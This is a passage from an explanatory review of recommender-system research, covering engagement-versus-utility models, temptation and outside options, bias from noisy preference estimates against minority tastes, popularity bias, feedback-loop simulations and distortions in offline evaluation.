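| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
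| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.85 | – | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Both changes to the original feed raise engagement from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the user's utility and the other eliminates most of it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement peaks at ten items, when utility reaches zero. Beyond that point, the user abruptly quits.

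Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v = 2 + p and q stays at 0.8. Utility then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls after that, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Engagement rises the whole way, so it is a good guide to utility only until p reaches about 0.55.

The main theorem covers cases where the content that maximises engagement is strictly worse for users than the content that maximises utility. The engagement-maximising content must then be more moreish, or hold system 2's interest for longer but have less value per item, or both. The second condition can hold without any impulsiveness. A short tutorial might solve a problem in two items with a value of 3 each, while a padded one takes four items with a value of 1.5 each. With W = 1, the padded tutorial doubles engagement and halves utility, from 4 to 2.

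A second theorem shows that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1, every item's average value is between 1.9 and 2.1, and the best possible feed would hold users for five items, then the loss is at most about 1.2 units of utility. Whether a real platform meets these conditions is an empirical question. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after sessions of different lengths. In their model, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction keeps rising with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q.

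The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that anything a person watches past the point where system 2 would stop is worthless, and that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that matter. It also has no measure of variety, so although it predicts a loss of utility, it doesn't predict whether consumption will narrow. A platform that pursues engagement might narrow consumption by filling the feed with a few kinds of content that are especially hard to stop watching, but a stream of very different videos could be just as hard to leave.

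### Temptation and the alternatives to the platform

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item people pick, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues study how long people stay. In the model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user would gain from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. The user chooses the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and can always choose something outside the platform. Ratings also depend on both values, but they give more weight to enrichment because people reflect more when rating an item than when choosing it.

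In the following example, choices put a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation, and ratings do the opposite.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
| Outside option: scrolling elsewhere | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | – |
| Outside option: studying for an exam | 9 | 4 | 5.25 | – |

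Suppose the user's alternative is scrolling elsewhere. A platform that learns from clicks recommends the cat video, and the user gains 2. A platform that learns from ratings recommends the documentary, but the user ignores it, scrolls elsewhere and gains only 1. The best recommendation is the science show, which is tempting enough that the user chooses it over scrolling and gains 6. If the platform offers all three, the user picks the cat video and gains 2 instead of 6, so the longer and more varied list leaves the user worse off.

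If the alternative is studying, the science show would tempt the student away from a gain of 9. The platform therefore does best to recommend the documentary, which the student will turn down.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the one item with the highest expected enrichment after the user chooses between it and the outside option. The proof assumes the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. They also propose a way to estimate the missing quantities from clicks, ratings and brief surveys about what people do off the platform.

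In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the strategy beat recommendations based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. The ranking of those four depended on what else people could do with their time. When the platform's content was more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings or even by true enrichment, because it kept people away from those less enriching alternatives. When the platform's content was less enriching, tempting recommendations drew people away from better uses of their time.

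The strategy also performed best in a simulation based on film ratings from MovieLens, but this is only limited support. MovieLens data don't record which films people chose from, so Anwar and colleagues had to generate the recommendations themselves. They used their own model both to estimate how tempting each film was and to simulate what users would choose.

Research on travel has also proposed that a platform should sometimes recommend something the user will refuse, or nothing at all. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates a city in which recommenders suggest restaurants, parks and concerts, largely according to their popularity and ratings. Utility is the enjoyment of a visit minus the cost of getting there. Compared with the travellers' own choices, a standard recommender raised the average utility of a trip from 0.052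 to 0.089, but it left 39.7% of travellers worse off and 43.8% better off. A version that held back suggestions with high expected regret made no suggestion 45% of the time. It raised average utility to 0.242 and cut the share who were worse off to 31.3%. The travellers were synthetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about real cities, but they show how a gain in average utility can hide losses for many users.

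### What users say they want

These models all assume a gap between what people choose and what they value. Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. This comparison separates the effect of the ranking from people's decisions about whom to follow.

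Users preferred the ranked tweets overall by a tiny margin, but they did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about that side.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed for each user from the collected tweets that user had rated highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's own politics. Giving people what they say they want could therefore raise utility by their own judgment while narrowing the range of views they see.

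For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 American social media users in their late teens and early twenties who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When these participants put together a feed for an imaginary person, they prioritised accuracy and diversity. They considered this feed more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and its sources were more reliable. The study can't show how common this gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because the researchers deliberately left out four people who didn't have one.

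The study also can't show that the participants would have read the feeds they made. The researchers asked them to choose for someone else so that they would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but this also meant that they didn't have to live with their choices. People don't always consume what they say they prefer. Anwar and colleagues recall that the first DVD one of them ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. That person returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

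## Why noisy estimates favour majority tastes

A platform may serve people with unusual tastes badly even if its users rate honestly, click only on what they value, and see no predicted scores, and even if it is designed only to recommend what they like best. The platform has only a little noisy evidence about each person, and when evidence is weak, the best guess is that a person likes what most people like.

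### A model with two kinds of user

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies this problem in a small model. A share α of users, less than half, likes minority content, and the rest like majority content. For example, 20% of listeners might like jazz and the other 80% pop. Music that a listener likes is worth 1 to them and other music is worth 0, so a group's welfare is the share of its members who get music they like.

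The system is given the size of each group but not which group a listener belongs to. It receives one signal per listener, a number that averages 0 for jazz fans and 1 for pop fans. Noise spreads the signals around these averages in a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation κ. The system then plays whichever music the listener is more likely to prefer.

Before the system sees the signal, the odds are four to one that the listener likes pop. It should therefore play jazz only if the signal is at least four times as likely to come from a jazz fan as from a pop fan. The two possibilities balance at a signal x* where

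α · exp(−x*² / 2κ²) = (1 − α) · exp(−(x* − 1)² / 2κ²)

Taking logarithms and solving gives the decision boundary

x* = 1/2 + κ² ln(α / (1 − α))

The system plays jazz for signals below x* and pop for signals above it. If the groups were equal in size, the logarithm would be 0 and the boundary would lie halfway between the two averages. With 20% jazz fans the logarithm is −1.39, so the boundary moves further into the jazz fans' side as noise increases. (Some later formulas in the paper halve the logarithm, apparently by mistake. The figures in this table follow from the boundary itself.)

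| Noise κ | Boundary x* | Jazz as a share of recommendations | Jazz fans' welfare | Pop fans' welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 19.8% | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 16.0% | 0.621 | 0.955 | 0.888 |
| 1 | −0.89 | 6.1% | 0.188 | 0.970 | 0.814 |
| 2 | −5.05 | 0.2% | 0.006 | 0.999 | 0.800 |

When the noise is 1, even a listener whose signal is exactly 0, the average for jazz fans, is recommended pop. A jazz fan is only 1.65 times as likely as a pop fan to produce that signal, and because pop fans are the majority, the chance that the listener likes jazz is only 29%.

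Jazz fans lose welfare whenever the noise increases. Pop fans lose little, and once the noise passes about 0.6 they start to gain from it, because the system plays pop to almost everyone. Much of this doesn't show in average welfare, which falls by only 8% as the noise goes from 0.5 to 1, while jazz fans lose 70% of theirs.

Favouring pop fans serves the system's goal of maximising average welfare. With noise of 0.5, a boundary halfway between the two groups would give 84% of each group the right music. This would be fairer, but average welfare would fall from 0.89 to 0.84 because more pop fans would get the wrong music, and they outnumber the other group four to one.

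Statisticians call this pull towards the typical case shrinkage. On the scale from jazz (0) to pop (1), the best estimate of a listener's position is 0.71 when the signal is 0 and the noise is 1. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average over all listeners, but the estimates for jazz fans are on average too close to pop.

This error shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the bias from self-selected ratings. Four independent signals with noise of 1 are as good as one with noise of 0.5, and sixteen are as good as one with noise of 0.25. Jazz fans' welfare would therefore rise from 0.19 with one signal to 0.62 with four and 0.95 with sixteen.

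### Other kinds of noise

Noise does not always reduce minority content's share of recommendations. Haupt's Proposition 1 shows that this share can range from zero to twice the minority's share of the population, depending on the noise. It is zero when the signal carries no information about users' tastes, because the system then recommends pop, the majority's preference, to everyone.

Jazz gets the maximum of 40% if the system recognises every jazz fan but mistakes a quarter of pop fans for jazz fans. Only half of the listeners it identifies as jazz fans are then correctly identified, so jazz and pop are equally good guesses for them. If it plays jazz to all of them, jazz fans' welfare is 1 and pop fans' welfare is 0.75. Something like this could happen if minority tastes are easier to detect, since a listener who plays an obscure jazz record reveals much more about their taste than one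 who plays a hit.

Jazz can't make up more than 40% of plays, because the system plays it only when at least half of the people with a given signal are jazz fans. For the same reason, pop fans' welfare can't fall below 0.75, although jazz fans' welfare can fall to zero.

According to Haupt's Theorem 1, symmetric noise never gives minority content more than the minority's share of the population. Noise is symmetric if every signal has a mirror image that pop fans are as likely to produce as jazz fans are to produce the original signal. The theorem's claim holds for the bell curves in the example at every level of noise, but not for all symmetric noise.

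Suppose the signal is a simple label, "jazz" or "pop", that is right 90% of the time for both groups. The "jazz" label then covers 18% of listeners correctly and 8% incorrectly. Jazz is the better guess for everyone with that label, so 26% of listeners get jazz even though only 20% like it. (The proof of the theorem reverses an inequality.)

The outcome depends on how often the evidence is too weak to outweigh the four-to-one odds in favour of pop. With a bell curve, this happens for many jazz fans. A label that is right 90% of the time always outweighs those odds, because it is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. A label that is right 75% of the time is only three times as likely to be right as wrong, so it never outweighs them and the system recommends pop to everyone.

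Symmetric noise never leaves the minority better served than the majority. If a signal is strong enough to make jazz the better guess even though jazz fans are the minority, its mirror image must be strong enough to make pop the better guess. Theorem 2, which depends on Theorem 1, implies a stronger result, that under symmetric noise pop fans lose at most a quarter as much welfare per person as jazz fans do. The label that is right 90% of the time is also a counterexample to this, because both groups lose 0.1.

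### What the model leaves out

Haupt's system makes one decision and does not use the result to update its estimates. A real system keeps collecting data, which should reduce the noise, but only if the new data are informative. A service that plays mostly pop to a jazz fan may get little information about how much she likes jazz, just as the greedy algorithm never corrected its mistaken estimate of playlist B.

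The model also has only two types of user, each of whom likes one kind of content. People with mixed tastes can have the opposite problem. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which minority users liked a minority topic and one majority topic equally. If the recommender had used their true tastes, about 45% of the items in their two-item lists would have come from the minority topic, but over 99% did. The recommender represented each user by a single vector, which could not be close to both topics at once, so it overstated these users' interest in the minority topic and gave them less variety than they wanted.

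### Tastes that a trained model cannot represent

Haupt's system makes the best possible use of its signal. A trained recommender, by contrast, may miss minority tastes even with perfect data, because it must summarise everyone's tastes with a limited set of numbers.

Suppose eight listeners like only a certain pop song and two like only a certain jazz song. A matrix factorisation model with one number per listener and one per song can reproduce the pop fans' choices or the jazz fans' choices, but not both. It makes the smallest total error by fitting the pop fans and predicting zero interest in the jazz song for everyone. It then predicts zero interest in both songs for the two jazz fans, and if it breaks ties by popularity, it recommends the pop song to them. This error is bias rather than noise, because collecting more data from the same listeners would not reduce it. A second number per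 listener and per song would let the model fit both groups.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the two groups like entirely different items, and that the model keeps every pattern in the majority's tastes but none in the minority's, because the minority's patterns are weaker. Every majority user then gets their favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item they don't like. Fedorova and colleagues also trained a language-model recommender on Goodreads data, and it mostly recommended popular books to readers who preferred niche ones. When the researchers altered the data so that many mainstream readers also shelved certain niche books, recommendations improved for the readers who liked those books, with little effect on overall accuracy.

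In practice, recommendation models represent popularity more strongly than any other pattern. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, broke down the predicted scores of three recommenders into separate patterns and found that the strongest matched the items' popularity almost perfectly, with a similarity above 0.98 out of 1. When the models used fewer numbers to represent each user and item, this pattern counted for more and popular items took up more of the recommendations. Models also learn this pattern first and the others more slowly, so they may rely on it too much when training stops. In data from Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of users' interactions but over 99.7% of a matrix factorisation model's recommendations.

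*When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) finds a similar problem with principal component analysis, another method of summarising ratings with a few numbers. The main components contain little information about less popular items. They also tend to represent individual popular items instead of what different items have in common.

### Grey sheep

Collaborative filtering researchers often call users with unusual tastes grey sheep, but they define the term differently. *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) applies it to anyone unlike most other users. In *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022), grey sheep are people who don't consistently agree or disagree with any group. *From Data to Decisions* (2024) places them between "white sheep", who share the majority's tastes, and "black sheep", whose tastes are highly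 unusual.

Haupt uses the term for small minorities, but a minority whose members share tastes is easier to serve than people whose tastes match nobody else's. Once a system has identified a few jazz fans, it can recommend to each of them what the others like. It can't do this for someone who fits no group, even if it measures other users' tastes more accurately. Content filtering may serve that person better because it doesn't depend on finding similar users.

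### Who gets worse recommendations

Popularity bias usually refers to the items a system recommends too often. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) distinguishes it from mainstream bias, which concerns the users a system serves badly. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2019), an early study of how popularity bias affects different users, divided film viewers into niche, diverse and blockbuster-focused groups. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) found that one common form of collaborative filtering recommended only popular films, even to the viewers with the most niche tastes. Many people have some niche tastes. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) found that, for about 83% of readers, unpopular books made up at least a fifth of what they had read.

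In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) compares three groups of 1,000 users, divided by how much they like popular items, on each of three platforms. The table gives results for a recommender that predicts a person's ratings from those of similar users. Popularity lift is how much more popular the recommended items are, on average, than the items the user has already consumed.

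| Users' interest in popular items | Average error on MovieLens (1–5 scale) | Popularity lift on MovieLens | Average error on MyAnimeList (1–10 scale) | Popularity lift on MyAnimeList |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 64% | 1.37 | 74% |
| Medium | 0.75 | 37% | 1.34 | 22% |
| High | 0.72 | 20% | 1.31 | 8% |

People with little interest in popular items got the least accurate predictions and the largest shift towards popular items, known as popularity lift. Their prediction errors were only 5% to 11% larger than those of the most mainstream group. Part of the difference in lift arises because it is measured as a percentage, and the same absolute increase is a larger percentage for someone who starts with obscure items. On the music site Last.fm, the least mainstream group again had the least accurate predictions but the smallest popularity lift. Kowald attributes the reversal in lift to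 the measure, which ignores how often people replay the same music.

Other recent results are more mixed. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) defines niche users as the half of users whose items are less popular on average. Its held-out test measured the share of each user's hidden choices that appeared among 20 recommendations. With a standard neural recommender, this share was lower for niche users than for all users on Amazon books (3.2% against 3.5%), about the same on Yelp (6.3% against 6.2%), and higher on Gowalla, where people record the places they visit (20.1% against 18.1%). Like any held-out test, this is weak evidence of how well the recommendations served people.

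Liu and colleagues also divided users by activity. Highly active niche users made up about a quarter of users and 39% to 45% of recorded interactions. Adding their data to the training set improved recommendations for users overall more than adding any other group's data. This fits the idea that recommendations for minority tastes are worse when data on those tastes is scarce. Very active users reveal their tastes more clearly, and their data can help the system identify others who share those tastes.

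Recommendations can also be too obscure. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) compared the popularity of each user's recommendations with that of their past choices. On three of four datasets, the recommendations were on average slightly less popular than the past choices, and on the fourth they matched well. On those three, they also covered too narrow a range of popularity, which resembles shrinkage towards the middle instead of towards the most popular items. These are averages over all users, so niche users may still have received recommendations that were too popular.

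Some of the disagreement may come from technical settings that studies often don't report. Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024), in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, tested five versions of the similar-users method on five artificial sets of book ratings. One setting was how many of a reader's "neighbours", the users with the most similar ratings, must have rated a book before the system could recommend it. When ratings were random, requiring two neighbours produced notable popularity bias, while requiring one did not. Raising the minimum increased the bias in all five datasets. An obscure book is much less likely than a bestseller to have two readers among anyone's neighbours, so a requirement that can guard against thin evidence also favours popular books.

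## Retraining on choices the recommender has shaped

Chaney and colleagues simulated many rounds of the feedback loop to test whether repeated retraining makes users' choices more alike than their tastes would justify, and whether this makes users worse off. A simulation records how much each item is truly worth to each user, which a real platform does not.

### How the simulated users choose

The model adapts that of Schmit and Riquelme to recommenders that give each user a different list. The utility of item i to user u is

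V_ui = P_ui + Q_ui

where P is the part that the user can foresee and Q is the rest. The platform knows neither. Each user has 20 numbers for tastes and each item has 20 numbers for attributes. Multiplying the two lists together, as in matrix factorisation, gives the average value of V, which lies between 0 and 1. Some tastes are much more common than others. On average, P makes up 98% of V.

At each step, every user consumes exactly one item, and nobody consumes the same item twice. If n is an item's position on the user's list, the user chooses the item with the highest value of

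n^(−0.8) × P_ui

The first factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth, so the user will choose the tenth item only if it looks more than six times as valuable as the top one. Chaney and colleagues picked the exponent to match the observed effect of position on clicks, and report that their results held for other exponents.

Ben's films show how position can override preference. He likes the comedy best and the thriller least, but the system ranks them the other way round. On a scale from 0 to 1, his choice looks like this:

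| Film | True utility V | Foreseen part P | Position n | n^(−0.8) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.6 | 0.588 | 1 | 1 | 0.588 |
| Crime caper | 0.7 | 0.686 | 2 | 0.574 | 0.394 |
| Comedy | 0.8 | 0.784 | 3 | 0.415 | 0.326 |

Ben watches the thriller and gets 0.6 instead of 0.8, even though he could tell that the comedy was better.

### One turn of the loop

When the matrix factorisation model retrains on this choice, Ben's vector moves closer to those of people who actually prefer thrillers. His next list of recommendations looks more like theirs, so his next choice probably will too.

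Ben can escape this only through new items. Ten arrive at each step, and the simulation mixes them into the recommendations to represent items that people find in other ways. If a new comedy appears near the top of Ben's list, he may choose it, and the log will finally contain some evidence of what he likes.

Chaney and colleagues describe the problem as the system over-exploiting its representation of users, which makes consumption more alike among people who would have enjoyed a broader range. They suggest that this may explain both the dominance of majority tastes and niche "echo chambers", since a system can push someone too far towards the tastes of the whole population or those of a small group.

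### The recommenders and the training schedules

The study compares six recommenders. Four are realistic: popularity ranking, content filtering, matrix factorisation, and social filtering, which favours items that the user's social connections have consumed. The other two are benchmarks. The random recommender orders items randomly, and the ideal recommender ranks them by their true utility to the user.

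Each simulated community has 100 users, and the results are averages over ten communities with different random seeds. (The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 steps, but both training schedules add up to 100, which at ten new items per step produces 1,000 items.)

With single training, users spend 50 start-up steps choosing among new items in random order. The system then trains once and makes recommendations for another 50 steps. With repeated training, the start-up period lasts only ten steps, and the system retrains at each of the remaining 90 steps on all the data collected so far.

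The main measure of homogenisation is how far the Jaccard index exceeds its value under ideal recommendations. If two people each picked 100 of the 1,000 items at random, they would share about ten, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.05.

### What repeated training did

When recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but this difference faded with time. With repeated training, the difference kept growing for every recommender except the random one, without a matching increase in utility.

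This result came from pairing each user with the one the system considered most similar. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, to see whether the whole population was becoming more alike. Under repeated training, it was:

| Recommender | Excess similarity of random pairs | Utility compared with random order |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Highest | Lower |
| Matrix factorisation | Middle | Lower |
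| Social filtering | Middle, close to matrix factorisation | Higher |
| Content filtering | Lowest of these four | Higher |

Matrix factorisation and social filtering homogenised the population to a similar degree, yet one gave users less value than a random list would have and the other gave them more. The amount of homogenisation is therefore, by itself, a poor indicator of whether a recommender serves people well.

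Homogenisation also differs from concentration on a few items. In the 2018 RecSys version of the study, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users about equally but produced different Gini coefficients. Suppose, for example, that four people form two pairs and choose from a catalogue of four items. If one pair consumes items 1 and 2 and the other consumes items 3 and 4, the Jaccard index within each pair is 1 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If all four people consume items 1 and 2, the index within each pair is still 1, but the Gini coefficient is 0.5.

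### Which users count as similar

The comparison of similar users depends heavily on how the researcher pairs them. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, discovered this by accident while trying to reproduce the study. They first paired users by their true tastes, which stay fixed, instead of by the system's estimates, which change at every retraining. The two versions differed by one line of code. When they paired users by true tastes, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users less than the ideal recommender did.

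Suppose the system thinks Ben is like Dev, a thriller fan, when his tastes are really the same as Eve's. The Jaccard indices might be:

| Pair | Ideal recommender | Actual recommender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Dev, alike according to the system | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Ben and Eve, alike in their true tastes | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The system has made Ben too similar to Dev and not similar enough to Eve. A researcher will report homogenisation after comparing only Ben and Dev, but the opposite after comparing only Ben and Eve. Both results are consistent with biased estimates, but neither shows that people in general have become more alike. The random pairs are better evidence for that, because they are chosen independently of both the system's estimates and the users' true tastes.

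The same Princeton group published a fuller replication in *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), using the original way of pairing users and running 400 trials of each recommender instead of ten. The results were qualitatively similar, with much more homogenisation when recommenders were trained repeatedly than when they were trained once. The group worked from the published description without the original code and used a different version of matrix factorisation, so the pattern doesn't depend on one program.

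This confirmation is weaker than it might seem from the 400 trials. The description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays on a user's list after its first appearance, so the researchers tried many specifications and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. Some of the agreement may come from that choice.

### Whether utility fell

The study's title says that algorithmic confounding "decreases utility", while its abstract says only that homogenisation increases "without gains in utility". The abstract is closer to the results, since under repeated training utility was lower than with random recommendations for two of the four realistic recommenders and higher for the other two.

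The matrix factorisation results best support the title's claim about lower utility. Matrix factorisation gave users more total utility than random recommendations when it was trained once, but less when it was trained repeatedly. This looks like damage from the feedback loop, and Chaney and colleagues conclude that training naively on confounded data can be a disadvantage.

But the two schedules differ in more than the loop. The model that trains once has 50 start-up choices per user, made before any recommender could influence them, while the model that trains repeatedly starts with ten. Its early estimates must be noisier, and the loop may preserve those errors, as when the music service stopped recommending playlist B. The schedules also differ in which items the system can recommend, because a model that trains only once cannot recommend items added later. Comparing each recommender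 with random order under the same schedule controls for the difference in items, but not the difference in start-up data. A cleaner test would retrain two copies of the same model equally often, one on choices it had influenced and the other on the same number of choices from random lists.

Chaney and colleagues attribute the success of content and social filtering to information that stays stable while the choices become more confounded. In their simulation, this information is unusually good. Content filtering uses a simplified version of the items' true attributes, and social filtering uses a network built from the similarity of users' true tastes. Matrix factorisation has only the choices to learn from. On a real platform, tags can be wrong and friends can have very different tastes, so the advantage of content and social filtering could be smaller.

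For every recommender in the study, individual users who got less utility relative to the ideal tended to be more homogenised with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes the system represents poorly may bear more of the harm, much like the jazz fans in Haupt's model.

This is a correlation, and poor preference estimates could cause both the homogenisation and the lower value to users. If the system wrongly estimates that Ben likes thrillers, he gets films he likes less and also ends up with the same films as Dev. Making his list different from Dev's would not help unless the new list suited him better. Random recommendations caused no excess homogenisation, but they still gave users less value than social or content filtering did.

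### How much the assumptions matter

The assumed average of 98% for the foreseen share of utility does not affect what people choose. If users could foresee exactly half of every item's value, all their values of P would shrink by the same proportion and the same item would still rank first. The important assumption is that the share barely varies from item to item. Its standard deviation is at most about 0.003, so users can rank the items almost perfectly by themselves.

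A recommender in this model therefore has almost no information to offer and can help or harm people only by moving items up and down the list. Real recommenders also introduce people to things they could not have judged in advance, and the simulation leaves out most of this benefit. It also leaves out the greater risk of misleading people who can't judge items for themselves. Chaney and colleagues expected a more realistic version of this assumption to strengthen their findings or leave them unchanged, but they did not report a test.

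Because nobody repeats an item, every user has consumed exactly 100 different items after 100 steps, whichever recommender they had. Individual diversity therefore cannot fall if it is measured by the number of items or by how evenly a user divides their time among them. According to the study, retraining encourages users to consume "a more narrow range of items", but its measure is overlap between users. Winecoff and colleagues point out that other simulations measure changes within one user's consumption instead.

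Users who cannot repeat items also use up the best ones. When the recommender is trained only once, utility slowly declines afterwards, and Chaney and colleagues attribute this to users running out of good items in a fixed pool. The decline would happen even with perfect estimates, so confounding does not cause it.

A later paper, *Recommendation System Simulations* (Chaney, 2021), reconsiders several of these choices. An item probably loses some value each time someone consumes it again, rather than keeping its full value or losing all of it after the first time. People also can't compare a thousand items at once, so many may go down the list and take the first item that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. Ben would then take the thriller if his threshold for P were 0.5, but would carry on to the comedy if it were 0.75. The harm from a badly ordered list would depend on how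 choosy people are.

Chaney also argues that a simulation will overestimate the influence of recommendations if it leaves out other ways of finding things, such as search engines and friends. She cites an estimate that at least 75% of product browsing on Amazon would probably happen without recommendations. The original simulation partly allows for this by mixing in new items, but Ben can't look for an old comedy he has heard about.

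The simulation also keeps tastes and supply fixed. Users never come to like thrillers by watching them, though later models allow for this. Lucherini and colleagues varied the supply by letting creators adjust what they made based on which of their items people had consumed. Individual creators narrowed their output under every recommender, including the random one, and most under popularity and social filtering.

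The Jaccard index can miss the consequences of this. If two people each stay loyal to a different creator and the creators' work becomes more alike, the two people still share no items, so the index stays at 0. Lucherini and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the average items that two users consumed. This distance increased more than under ideal recommendations, which they took as a sign of homogenisation, though a greater distance would normally mean the users had become less alike.

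Finally, the simulation gives variety no value of its own. Chaney and colleagues expect that including it would make the effects larger.

### Why held-out data hide the problem

Chaney and colleagues also tested whether held-out data would show which recommender serves users better. They simulated two identical communities, one served by social filtering and the other by matrix factorisation. They trained both methods on 80% of each community's choices and tested them on the remaining 20%. Each method scored higher on data from the community it had served. Social filtering gave users more true utility in both cases, so the worse recommender scored higher on data from the matrix factorisation community.

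The measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when a system places the hidden items nearer the top of its list. A hidden item in position n adds 1/log₂(n + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the best possible total. Suppose the only hidden item for Ben is the thriller he watched because it was at the top. A system that repeats the mistake and ranks the thriller first scores 1. A system that estimates his real tastes correctly ranks it third, behind the comedy and the caper, and scores 1/log₂4, or 0.5.

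The same thing happens when users become too alike. If Ben and Dev have both been watching the thrillers the recommender gave them, a system that treats them as the same person will predict their hidden choices well.

Chaney and colleagues warn that this could affect widely used public datasets. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, so its data may favour collaborative filtering. Douban recommends popular content, so its data may favour methods that use popularity.

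Real ratings show a similar distortion. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) compares held-out tests with tests on items that researchers picked at random for people to rate. One dataset, from Yahoo's music service, includes ratings of random songs, like the data that Marlin and colleagues analysed. The following comparison gives nDCG scores for two systems, matrix factorisation and Bayesian personalised ranking, which learns to place items a user has chosen above items the user hasn't.

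| Test data | Bayesian personalised ranking | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out ratings | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| Held-out ratings of the five most-rated songs | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| Held-out ratings of the other 995 songs | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Ratings of random songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

Matrix factorisation did better on 92% of the held-out ratings and on the random songs, but five heavily exposed songs reversed the overall result. The difference on random songs is statistically significant but very small, so choosing the wrong system here would do listeners little harm.

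Jadidinejad and colleagues' wider comparison is more worrying. They ranked 104 versions of various recommenders by both kinds of test. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.62 for the songs, but only 0.20 for a smaller dataset in which 290 people using a simulated online shop each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 random ones.

They propose scoring the heavily exposed items separately from the rest, then averaging the two scores, weighted by the number of ratings behind each. This raised tau to 0.71 for songs and 0.28 for coats. Leaving out the five most-rated items did slightly better for songs, at 0.72, and much better for coats, at 0.51.

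Held-out tests can also favour popularity over personal taste. In simulations from *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian, 2020), missing data sometimes made a popularity recommender appear to beat a perfect personalised one. A platform that trusted such a result would replace the perfect recommender with one that shows everyone the same list.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) describes its simulations as encouraging about current evaluation methods, though they also revealed effects that offline tests alone would have missed. *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015) notes that a live trial can take days or weeks, whereas historical data let a company try several methods quickly without affecting users. It proposes weighting the historical data to reduce the live system's influence.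 Chaney and colleagues tried weighting in a preliminary experiment with repeated training and found that it could raise utility and reduce homogenisation at the same time.

A platform can also collect data outside the loop, as Netflix does for the model that chooses which artwork to show for a title. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that evaluations on ordinary logs underestimate a new model whenever it disagrees with the one that produced the logs. Netflix therefore shows a small fraction of its members artwork chosen at random with known probabilities, and evaluates new models on those members' responses. Of three new versions of the artwork model, the one that did best on these data was also the only one to bring a significant improvement in a live test. But the responses are still actions such as pressing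 play, not direct measures of utility.

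## Later models with real consumption data and changing tastes

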